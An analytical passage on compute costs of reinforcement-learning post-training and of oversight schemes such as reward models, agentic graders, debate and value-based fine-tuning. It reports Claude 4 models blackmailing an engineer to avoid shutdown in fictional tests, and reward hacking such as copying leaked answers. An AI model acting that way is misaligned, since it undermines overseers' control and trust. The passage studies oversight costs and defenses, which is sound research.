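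This argument's weak point is that it treats all bits as equally useful. Much of what a model learns from a web page is which of several near-synonyms the writer happened to pick, while the single bit from a rollout indicates whether the model's own method worked. The 11 and 16 bits are also upper limits, because a well-trained model already predicts most tokens fairly well and so learns much less from each new one.

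Richer feedback can also raise the limit on information per rollout in reinforcement learning. A grader that reports ten yes-or-no judgements could supply up to ten bits per rollout, although adding them into one score from 0 to 10 cuts the maximum to about 3.5 bits. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token, so the one-bit limit applies to training the teachers but not to training the student. An oversight scheme that replaces a pass-or-fail test with detailed judgements might therefore recover some of its cost by teaching the model more per rollout, if the judgements are accurate.

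#### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI replied that published data on reinforcement-learning scaling are limited, and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1. The differences Khatri and colleagues measured between recipes make such a gain in efficiency plausible. A chart from 2024 shows the slope for one recipe, one base model and one competition, and a better recipe could have a steeper slope or a higher ceiling.

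A different objection, from readers on the forums that discussed Ord's posts, was that developers had turned to reinforcement learning because it was then the cheaper way to improve a model, by a factor of perhaps 30, not because pretraining had stopped working. These readers added that hardware had limited the size of models that companies could serve to customers, and that newer systems were about to relax that limit. They expected the scale-up of reinforcement learning from 2025 to 2027 to be a one-time boost, after which pretraining would again account for more of the progress. Ord largely agreed. He distinguished the scaling laws, which may still hold, from the growth in pretraining compute and from the practical value of each tenfold increase in that compute.

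OpenAI has since published data that fit the readers' prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's pretraining results going back to GPT-3.5, measured in perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the pretraining loss, where the loss is the average of −ln *p* and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions.

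GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress over that period therefore came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

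The timing of the break is less certain than those figures suggest. The test set is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. But if the acceleration is real, at least one leading developer is getting much more from pretraining than it did in 2025.

The effect on post-training's share depends on how OpenAI achieved it. More pretraining compute would lower the share unless reinforcement learning compute grew as fast. Better data or algorithms could improve the loss without changing the compute ratio. The chess results suggest that a better base model also makes reinforcement learning more productive, which gives a developer with a new base model reason to spend more on both stages. The share therefore seems likely to keep rising and falling between generations.

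### How a limit on pretraining loss could raise the share

Policy could push the share much higher than returns alone would. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss data to support a proposal that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone.

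A limit of this kind based on loss alone would restrict the base model but not the growth of reinforcement learning. Suppose a hypothetical developer uses 80 units of compute on pretraining and 20 on post-training, and has three times as much total compute for its next model.

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Next model, no limit, same ratio | 240 | 60 | 20% |
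| Next model, loss held at the current level | 80 | 220 | 73% |
| Same limit, after better methods halve the cost of reaching that loss | 40 | 260 | 87% |

The last two rows assume that the developer spends its whole budget on training. With returns flattening on a fixed base, it might instead spend some of the money on inference or experiments. Even so, under such a limit, nearly all additional training compute would go into the stage where developers apply most oversight. Doubling the cost of post-training would then raise the total training bill by 73% or 87% instead of 20%.

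According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki's own list of problems with the proposal includes advances outside pretraining, the difficulty of comparing developers, the weak link between loss and specific dangers, and uncertainty about how low the loss can go. They support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits. But they think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into an AI system that does AI research better than people do. That system could then help build stronger ones despite the proposed limit.

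Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. It compares open reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models whose base had the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that carries over to closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. It would probably do less, since developers who couldn't improve their base models would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over, especially to a world with a limit in force, for which there are no data.

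Anthropic's chief science officer answered the proposal in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called pretraining loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In his examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

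Kaplan also thought that developers could evade a limit with almost no downside, by training models in a way that worsened the measured loss but not the models' capabilities. As an extreme example, Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch anything this crude but might miss some subtler versions.

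Kaplan's remaining objection, the most relevant to oversight, is that if a rule restricts only pretraining, companies will put more into reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier route to capability because it can produce behaviour that people didn't intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The claim comes from a competitor of OpenAI and doesn't include how often environments fail. But it fits the reward hacking that DeepSeek and Cursor described, and it implies that a limit on loss could increase both the need for oversight and its cost.

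Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. These would reduce the compute needed to train the permitted base model, as in the last row of the table, and free still more of the budget for post-training.

Limits on total compute would cover both pre-training and post-training, but they can miss models that advance the frontier. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations. According to 凤凰网's report on Kaplan's article, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took far fewer.

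Kaplan wants developers to track three things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all of its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A limit on the finished model's capability would apply equally to gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning, so developers would have no regulatory reason to move compute from one stage to the other. Post-training's share of compute would again depend on the returns to each stage.

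## Splitting a reinforcement-learning run into generating, learning and judging

Post-training's share of total training compute limits how much an oversight scheme can add to the total. How much the scheme adds to post-training itself depends on how a reinforcement-learning run already uses its compute, especially how much goes to judging.

### The cost of each token

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, split a run's compute into three parts:

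C_total = C_search + C_learning + C_reward

C_search is the compute for generating rollouts. C_learning is the compute for updating the policy, the model being trained. C_reward is the compute for running a reward model or any other learned judge.

The 2*ND* and 6*ND* rules give each part. Let *N* be the policy's active parameters, *R* the judge's and *T* the number of rollout tokens. If the policy learns once from every token it writes, and the judge reads every token once, then:

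- C_search = 2*NT*
- C_learning = 6*NT*
- C_reward = 2*RT*

Each rollout token therefore takes 8*N* + 2*R* FLOP, and judging makes up *R*/(4*N* + *R*) of the total. This share depends only on the judge's size relative to the policy's.

| Judge and policy | *R*/*N* | Judging as a share of the run's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A rule or test | 0 | About 0% |
| 6-billion-parameter judge, 175-billion policy | 0.03 | 0.8% |
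| Judge and policy of equal size | 1 | 20% |
| 7-billion judge, 3-billion policy | 2.3 | 37% |
| 70-billion judge, 7-billion policy | 10 | 71% |

All of these pairings have precedents. OpenAI used the sizes in the second row for InstructGPT. DeepSeek trained V3's reward model from V3's fine-tuned checkpoints, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, so the two were the same size. The fourth row matches Wilhelm and Kao's experiment. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions the pairing in the last row as a way to get better alignment from a small model.

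The three parts leave out the environment in which an agent works. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) counts interactions with the environment as a separate item in resource estimates, alongside generation, reward computation and updates. This matters for verifiable rewards, which need almost no model compute but can still be slow. DeepSeek's module for rule-based rewards loads no model onto a GPU, but it is slow enough that DeepSeek runs it in parallel with other work to hide the delay. *DeepSeek-R1* also attributes the project's limited use of large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering to long evaluation times.

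### The four models in a PPO run

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, typically uses four language models: the policy, a frozen reference copy, a reward model and a value model. *ReaL* (2024) counts six calls to them in each training step. The policy generates rollouts, the other three models each process them, and then the policy and the value model each learn from them.

The table gives the passes for each rollout token when all four models have *N* parameters. A forward pass takes 2*N* FLOP and a backward pass 4*N*.

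| Model | What it does | Forward passes | Backward passes | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the rollout, then learns from it | 2 | 1 | 8*N* |
| Reference | Gives the probabilities used to penalise drift | 1 | 0 | 2*N* |
| Reward model | Scores the rollout | 1 | 0 | 2*N* |
| Value model | Predicts the reward, then learns to predict it better | 2 | 1 | 8*N* |
| **Total** | | **6** | **2** | **20*N*** |

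Only the reward model does any judging, and it uses 10% of the FLOP. The value model uses 40%. The reference model and the value model are both used for the update, so it makes sense to count them as learning, which brings learning to 16*N* of the 20*N*.

The value model also needs much more memory than the reward model because it is trained during the run. Sheng and colleagues explain that a model running only forward passes has to store its weights, while a model being trained also has to store its gradients and optimiser states.

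### What newer recipes leave out

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the value model, and verifiable rewards remove the reward model as well. Some developers also drop the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, so they don't need that copy either.

| Recipe | Models | FLOP per token | Judging share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 4 | 20*N* | 10% |
| GRPO with a reward model | 3 | 12*N* | 17% |
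| GRPO with a verifiable reward | 2 | 10*N* | About 0% |
| The same without a reference copy | 1 | 8*N* | About 0% |

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) both use the recipe in the last row for maths. It uses a single model and needs almost no compute for judging, so it is the least compute-intensive common baseline to measure an oversight scheme against.

The same judge adds a larger percentage to a run's compute when the rest of the run uses less. Adding an equal-sized reward model to a PPO run that had none would raise its FLOP by 11%, from 18*N* to 20*N*, while adding it to the recipe that uses the least compute would raise the FLOP by 25%, from 8*N* to 10*N*.

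GRPO uses less compute per token than PPO, but it needs several rollouts for each question. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* says that developers typically need groups of at least 64 to match PPO's stability, although DeepSeek-R1-Zero and MiMo-V2.6-Pro both used 16. Removing the value model cuts compute from 20*N* to 12*N* FLOPs per token, a saving of 40%. That saving would disappear if a developer had to generate more than about 1.7 times as many rollout tokens to compensate.

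DeepSeek's own comparison suggests that GRPO's advantage over PPO is mostly that it is cheaper and more convenient. On a maths task with a small model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its default value, but came close once DeepSeek tuned that setting. DeepSeek also argues that value models are poorly suited to long reasoning, because a model may later take back something it wrote, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial answer.

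### An experiment with a fixed budget

Wilhelm and Kao tested how generating, learning and judging trade off under a fixed total budget. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on maths problems, using GRPO with two rollouts per problem and up to 2,048 tokens per rollout. They used LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of training that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

To compare rewards, they fixed the policy at 3 billion parameters. They tried three compute budgets and nine sizes of added matrices with each of five rewards. Three rewards were rules: one scored only the final answer, one also scored the format, and one gave partial credit. The fourth used a stand-in for step-by-step judging that takes little compute. The fifth used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores the individual steps of an answer.

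Their main measure was the update fraction, C_learning divided by C_total. The runs with the highest reward had an update fraction of about 0.72 under the three rule-based rewards and about 0.44 under the process reward model.

Simple arithmetic explains most of that drop. LoRA still runs the frozen weights during training, so Wilhelm and Kao count a LoRA update as slightly more than 85% of the compute of a full update. At the usual 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 for a full update on it, a 3-billion-parameter policy takes about 6 billion FLOP to generate a token and 15.4 billion to learn from it. Learning is then 72% of the total. The 7-billion-parameter judge adds 14 billion FLOP per token, which lowers learning's share to 43.5% although the compute used for learning hasn't changed.

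So the result shows how much the judge cost, but gives very little evidence about how much learning a run needs. Wilhelm and Kao make the same point, and they explicitly don't claim a best fraction that holds for other tasks, models or judges. They tested one model family on maths, with LoRA and few repeated runs. In separate runs with policies of three sizes, a flat line predicted the reward better than any curve based on the update fraction.

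The best fraction for the low-compute stand-in was about 0.45, almost the same as for the real process reward model. This is hard to explain, because a judge that used little compute should have left the fraction near 0.72. The accounting may have assigned the stand-in the compute of a full model.

The experiment also provides weak evidence on whether the judge was worth the compute it used. On 500 held-out maths problems, the best run with the process reward model got 71.4% right, and the best runs with the other rewards got between 69.8% and 70.8%. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the runs are indistinguishable. If the compute budgets really were equal, the process reward model left the policy about 40% fewer rollout tokens to learn from, yet the policy did about as well. Better feedback may have made up for the missing tokens, but the test is too small to show it.

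The best setting also depended on the measure. Accuracy on the held-out problems was often highest in the runs with the most updates, while a shared judge of reasoning quality gave its highest scores to a middle setting.

### Why reading costs less than writing

FLOP counts overstate how much hardware time a simple reward model takes compared with generation. Writing and reading a token both take 2*N* FLOP, but writing takes much longer because the policy produces one token at a time. A reward model can process all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel, so it uses each load of the weights for many more tokens.

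*RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) adds that writing gets harder as the text grows. The chips must also fetch stored results for all the earlier tokens (the "KV cache"), so memory traffic increasingly limits speed. *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts generation at over 68% of PPO-style training time, even though three other models read every rollout and two models learn from it.

To estimate the gap roughly, suppose a step without a learned judge takes 100 units of chip time, with 70 spent generating and 30 learning. This split is within the range of the measurements described earlier. Learning does 6*N* FLOP per token in its 30 units. A judge the same size as the policy does 2*N* FLOP per token, which takes 10 units if it reads as efficiently as the policy learns. Generating takes 70 units for the same 2*N*, so reading a token takes about a seventh as long as generating one. The judge adds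 25% to the run's FLOP but only 10% to its chip time.

Only judges that read without generating text have this advantage. *WeChat-YATT* (2025) notes that developers can replace a scoring model with a generative one, which writes its verdict as text, and that the generative model is more accurate when it reasons first. Each token of that reasoning takes as much compute as a rollout token. The next table applies the one-seventh figure to some invented cases in which the judge is as large as the policy.

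| Rollout length (tokens) | Tokens the grader writes | Grading time compared with writing the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 14% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 19% |
| 20,000 | 17,000 | 99% |
| 500 | 2,000 | 414% |
| 130,000 | 10,000 | 22% |

A grader loses the advantage when it writes nearly as many tokens as the rollout contains. This happens easily with short chat answers but is less likely with long agent sessions, where even a long judgment is much shorter than the rollout.

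An agentic grader, which can open files and run commands, uses additional compute because it in effect produces a rollout of its own. It works in turns, as the policy does, and reads files and test output that weren't in the original rollout. While it waits for a command to finish, its stored results either take up memory or have to be rebuilt afterwards. But unlike a reward model that reads the whole rollout, it can save compute by skipping parts.

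### Where the money went for MiMo-V2.6-Pro

Xiaomi is one of the few developers to have published this split for a large run. Of the $2.6 million it spent on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 43.8% (about $1.14 million) went to generating rollouts, 43.5% (about $1.13 million) to learning and 12.7% (about $330,000) to grading. Grading added 14.5% to the combined cost of generating and learning.

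The 12.7% is an average over tasks with very different judges:

- Coding made up 68% of the training tasks. Tests decide whether a solution passes, and agentic graders then compare the solutions that passed.
- For general office work, code checks the facts that have a definite answer, such as values in a database, and a fine-tuned MiMo model judges the rest against a rubric.
- Visual design gets both individual scores and comparisons within a group. When the task is to copy a given design, the reward comes mainly from measures such as pixel similarity.
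- Cybersecurity tasks need no learned judge. The agent has to trigger a particular bug, and a program checks whether the type and location of the crash match the known report. Xiaomi rejected language-model judges here because they gave different verdicts on the same input.

A developer that trained only on tasks like those in the last group would spend almost nothing on grading, while one that trained only on open-ended design might spend far more than 12.7%.

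#### Two ways of grading code

Two solutions that pass the same tests can still differ in quality. One may fix the cause of a bug in three lines, while the other rewrites half a file and switches off a safety check. Xiaomi tries to reward the better solution with two methods, which it uses on separate sets of coding tasks.

Xiaomi uses the first, groupwise reward synthesis, on some of the tasks that the model usually passes. Before training, an agent compares several attempts at a task and writes two rubrics, one for the solution and one for how the model reached it. During training, a grader enters each rollout's environment and scores it against both. The final reward is the test result (0 or 1) multiplied by the two scores, so a passing rollout with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72 and a failing one gets 0. The developer pays for the comparison once per task and for the grading on every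 rollout. In return, the model can still learn from a group in which every rollout passes.

The second method, groupwise advantage redistribution, does the comparison during training. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe it in detail:

1. The system waits until all the rollouts for a task have finished, and keeps the group only if some passed and some failed.
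2. A grader gets all of them in one workspace, with the code and the test results. It starts from a turn-by-turn summary, reads the parts that look important and runs its own checks if it is still unsure.
3. It looks for solutions that the model copied from a leaked answer, a form of reward hacking, and sets the reward of confirmed cases to zero.
4. It scores the remaining passing solutions from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The approach counts for 30%, precision for 25%, keeping changes small for 20%, avoiding side effects for 15% and fitting the style of the codebase for 10%.
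5. The scores and any serious problems place each solution in one of three tiers, and its tier and rank determine a factor. In the Flash runs the factor was 1 for the best solution in the top tier, 0.9 for others in that tier, 0.4 to 0.85 for the middle tier and 0.2 for the bottom tier.

The system multiplies each passing rollout's advantage by its factor, then scales up the results so that their sum stays the same. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, each passing rollout starts with an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one with −0.25, because Xiaomi subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With factors of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4, the four passing rollouts' advantages become 0.95, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.38. These still add up to 3, but the best passing solution now has two and a half times the advantage of the worst.

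Xiaomi's first grader, Claude Opus 5, was too slow, taking about 2,000 seconds per group. A fine-tuned version of MiMo-V2.6-Pro cut that to about 600. Grading one group now overlaps with generating rollouts for others, so the chips don't sit idle. If the grader returns something unusable, the system falls back on the test results alone. The grader also adds a point of failure, and Xiaomi had to restart the Pro run once because the network connection to it had failed.

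#### Testing the grader on Flash

Xiaomi tested what online grading contributes by training the smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, only on coding tasks, with and without the second method. Each step used 128 tasks with 16 rollouts each, compared with 1,568 tasks in the main runs. Another run used the grader's factors but skipped the scaling that restores the sum. The table gives the results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, after 28 training steps, with three attempts per task.

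| | Tests only | Grading without restoring the sum | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50.2% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| Turns per attempt | 132.3 | 143.5 | 111.6 |
| Tokens per attempt | 191,900 | 236,000 | 172,900 |

The tests-only run reached 58.5% at step 20 before it collapsed. Its attempts kept getting longer, more of them hit the length limit, and Xiaomi stopped it at step 28. The full-method run peaked at 63.4% at step 44. On SWE-bench Pro, a second coding benchmark, the tests-only run levelled off at about 59%, while the full-method run reached 62.5% at step 52.

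The middle column shows that good judgements aren't enough. That run used the same kind of grading, but it lowered the rewards of weaker solutions, which left the penalties for failure too strong by comparison. Its training rollouts grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens in 30 steps, while those under the full method grew from 46,500 to 69,900. A developer could pay for an expensive judge and lose much of the benefit because of a poorly designed update rule.

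Claude Opus 5 also rated the graded model's code higher. It reviewed solutions to 30 tasks without knowing which run they came from, and gave the graded model an average of 4.03 out of 5, against 3.70 for the other model. But it used the same five criteria as the grader in training, so the higher score mainly confirms that the model learned what the grader rewarded.

The comparison is good evidence that the whole package helped in this setting. It is much weaker evidence that an agentic grader was necessary, because several things changed at once:

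- **The grader was a larger model than the policy.** It had 42 billion active parameters and Flash has 15 billion. Some of the gain may come from a stronger model passing on its judgement, and Xiaomi reports no run in which Flash graded itself or a plain reward model did the job.
- The grader also took rewards away from solutions that relied on leaked answers. Dong and colleagues don't separate the effect of this from the effect of ranking.
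- A cheap rule might have prevented much of the collapse. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a penalty for overlong solutions that slows the growth in length, but gives no comparison between a run with tests and that penalty and a run with the grader.
- The runs had equal numbers of steps, not equal compute. The graded run had to pay for its grader, although shorter rollouts saved some money.

The last of these might not matter much. The graded model's attempts were 10% shorter on DeepSWE and 14% shorter on SWE-bench Pro. If training rollouts shrank by as much, the saving would offset most or all of the compute used for grading, assuming grading took the same proportion of compute as it did for the Pro model. The proportion was probably larger for Flash, since the same grader was used with a much smaller policy. The grader uses 84 billion FLOP to read a token, while writing a token and learning from it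 takes 120 billion for Flash and 336 billion for Pro.

The experiments also don't test the method at full scale. After the main runs, which mixed coding with other tasks, Pro scored 71.9% on DeepSWE and Flash 67.9%, but Xiaomi has no ungraded run of that size to compare them with. It doesn't report a separate test at any scale of the first method, which uses rubrics written in advance.

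## Pricing an added oversight scheme

Suppose a developer spends *P* on pretraining and *Q* on post-training, then adds an oversight scheme that runs on every rollout. The scheme's cost grows with the number and length of the rollouts, as most post-training costs do, so it is roughly a fixed multiple of *Q*. That multiple is the oversight ratio, *k*. The training bill rises from *P* + *Q* to *P* + *Q* + *kQ*, and the increase as a fraction of the original bill is

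*kQ* / (*P* + *Q*) = *k* × *s*

where *s* is post-training's share of the bill before the developer adds the scheme. If the share is 20%, a scheme that costs half as much as the rest of post-training adds 10% to the bill.

The table applies the formula to five shares from developers' disclosures, which differ in their units and reliability.

| Post-training share (*s*) | *k* = 0.145 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 |
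|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 1.75% (InstructGPT) | 0.25% | 1.75% | 5.25% |
| 9% (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 1.3% | 9% | 27% |
| 50% (Grok 4, read literally) | 7.3% | 50% | 150% |
| 85% (Composer 2.5, upper limit) | 12% | 85% | 255% |

The 0.145 is Xiaomi's grading cost for MiMo-V2.6-Pro divided by the cost of the rest of its reinforcement learning. A *k* of 1 doubles the cost of post-training, and a *k* of 3 is in the range of a full debate under the assumptions below. The overhead increases by a factor of 425 down each column and about 21 across each row, so over these ranges it depends more on post-training's share of compute than on the choice of scheme.

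The overhead is at most *k*, and reaches it when post-training accounts for all of a company's training compute, as it does for a company that starts from someone else's open model.

The post-training share and *k* have to be in the same unit. The invented model with 100 billion active parameters had a post-training share of 17% in FLOP and 33% in GPU-hours, at 10% utilisation. A reward model as large as the policy has a *k* of 0.25 in FLOP but about 0.10 in GPU-hours, so it adds 4.2% to total training FLOP or 3.3% to total GPU-hours. Multiplying the FLOP figure for *k* by the GPU-hour share gives 8.3%, which is 2.5 times the correct GPU-hour figure.

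A published share may already include some oversight. Xiaomi's reinforcement-learning bill for MiMo-V2.6-Pro includes about $330,000 for grading, which added 1.1% to 2.3% to the estimated cost of pretraining and the rest of the reinforcement learning.

### Schemes whose cost does not grow with rollouts

Some oversight costs a fixed amount, *F*, however long the reinforcement learning runs. Its overhead is *F*/(*P* + *Q*), which falls as the training bill grows. A $1 million scheme adds 5% to a $20 million training bill but only 0.5% to a $200 million one. A scheme with a *k* of 0.145 adds 7.3% to both bills if post-training accounts for 50% of each.

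*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme of the fixed kind. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%.

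A quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, did as well with 3 million tokens. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader automated test of misaligned behaviour, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass the three original tests.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on a large set of these stories and documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

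This kind of training takes very little compute. Training on *M* tokens takes 6*NM* FLOP and pretraining on *D* tokens takes 6*ND*, so the ratio is *M*/*D*, whatever the size of the model. For 85 million training tokens and 30 trillion pretraining tokens, the ratio is about 0.0003%. One reinforcement-learning step for MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses 32 to 44 times as many tokens as the 85-million-token dataset, and the 3 million tokens of advice are only as long as 20 to 27 of Xiaomi's average rollouts.

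Generating the data takes more tokens than its final length implies, because Claude drafts each prompt, reviews it, writes a response and then rewrites the response. Skipping the rewrite would be a poor way to save tokens, since leaving it out raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 19%. But even if Claude wrote a hundred tokens for every one it kept, the advice dataset would take 300 million tokens, about a tenth of one of Xiaomi's steps. Research probably takes more compute than generating the data, because the team tried many versions of its datasets and each version needed a training run and a set of tests.

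#### What a one-off scheme can miss

An added oversight scheme is useful only if its effects survive the reinforcement learning that follows. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by running reinforcement learning on four versions of a small Claude model, each prepared differently. The versions trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage throughout. But the reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness, which the team expected to reduce misalignment anyway, so the result is weaker evidence about the long coding and reasoning runs that account for much of post-training's growth. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it also changed other parts of its training.

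The team says that these methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, and doesn't claim that they would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards on tasks that encourage it. One-off training takes little compute because nothing has to inspect each rollout, but for the same reason it can't correct a reward that reinforces the wrong behaviour. As reinforcement learning grows, there are more chances for such a reward to do harm. One-off training can reduce the need for judging during the run, but can't replace it.

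Another finding is that adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to existing harmlessness tasks gave a small but significant improvement on the same kind of dilemma, although the tools were never useful for the task. This change affects every rollout, but it only makes prompts slightly longer and needs no new judge, so *k* is close to zero.

#### Costs that grow with the number of tasks

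Other checks must be repeated for each new task but not for each rollout. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, a coding agent attempts each coding task four times before training, and an auditing agent checks whether the tests accepted a wrong solution or rejected a right one. In training, each task gets 16 rollouts. If an attempt costs as much to generate as a training rollout, and generation is half of the run's cost before grading, the four attempts are equivalent to a *k* of about 0.125 when each task appears once. If each task appears ten times, *k* falls to about 0.013. Both figures exclude the cost of the auditing agent's work.

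Xiaomi also ran a "hack agent" on the prepared tasks to look for ways to cheat. Each round of repairs exposed more weaknesses, and Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent couldn't find a working exploit in any task. During the final training runs, confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of rollouts. Xiaomi doesn't report the cost of this work separately, but a developer that trains for longer on the same tasks can spread that cost over more rollouts.

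### Estimating *k* for different schemes

The following estimates use one set of assumptions:

- Without the scheme, the run uses a verifiable reward and takes 8*N* FLOP per rollout token.
- Generating takes 70% of the chip time and learning takes 30%. Reading a token takes a seventh as long as writing one.
- Every model is the same size as the policy.
- A rollout has 20,000 tokens. A critique, a debate statement or a verdict has 5,000, including any hidden reasoning.
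- A tool-using grader also reads 10,000 tokens of files and test output.
- In a debate, the participants and the judge see only the short visible part of each answer, so reading costs little enough to ignore.

| Scheme | *k* in FLOP | *k* in chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model pass | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Written critique, then a reward model reads the rollout and critique | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Tool-using grader on each rollout | 0.44 | 0.33 |
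| Short debate: one answer, one critique from a critic in training, one verdict | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Full debate: two answers, four statements, one verdict | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Full debate with eight verdicts | 2.5 | 3.4 |

#### Reward models, critiques and graders

A reward-model pass takes little compute unless the reward model is larger than the policy. InstructGPT's reward model was one twenty-ninth the size of its policy, which makes *k* less than 0.01 in FLOP. In Wilhelm and Kao's experiment, the judge was more than twice the size of the policy, and *k* was 0.65.

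The compute needed for a written critique depends mostly on its length relative to the answer. If both have 500 tokens, *k* rises to 1.0 in chip time. On a scale where the original run takes 100 units of chip time, the critic takes 10 to read the answer and 70 to write the critique, and a reward model takes 20 to process both.

The estimate of 0.33 for a tool-using grader is more than twice Xiaomi's measured 0.145. Xiaomi's figure is an average that includes tasks with no learned judge, and its coding grader compares all 16 rollouts in one session, starting from a summary. If all the grading compute went to coding, which makes up 68% of the tasks, and rollouts used the same compute in every domain, *k* for coding would be 0.21, still well below 0.33. A grader that wrote as much as the policy, perhaps because it solved each task again to check the answer, would have a *k* of 0.8.

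#### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game between two agents. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

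Debate takes a lot of compute because both debaters are trained on what they write, whereas a frozen grader only reads and writes. In the full debate above, the second answer takes as much compute as the original rollout. The four statements together take the same amount again, and one verdict adds 17.5% of the rollout's compute.

The second answer may not require extra compute, though, because algorithms such as GRPO already generate many answers to each question, and a developer could pair these up for debates. The scheme would then add only the statements and the verdict, shared between two rollouts, and *k* would fall from 2.2 to about 0.6. Whether the developer reuses answers in this way affects *k* more than the exact number of turns does.

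For an agent that acts in an environment, Irving and colleagues call for one debate per action. In an agent session with 250 actions and 130,000 tokens, each action averages 520 tokens. A debate with four statements of 1,000 tokens each would be nearly eight times as long as the action. That alone would make *k* about 8, which would add 400% to the training cost if post-training made up 50% of training compute. Debating the finished session would take far less compute, but the judge would have to assess hundreds of actions at once.

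The debate can stop once training is over, because the trained agent only has to give its answer. The debate's cost is therefore entirely a training cost, unlike that of a safeguard that runs whenever someone uses the model.

#### What debate cost in practice

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems with a weaker, frozen model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each rollout in both versions, so the number of votes per rollout doesn't explain the difference in cost.

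About half of each batch trained the critic, so a developer would need about twice as many steps to give the problem-solver the same amount of training. That makes *k* about 1 relative to the baseline. The team also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. If that quadrupled the number of steps again, *k* would be 7. Debate took longer to reach its peak accuracy, so *k* could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7.

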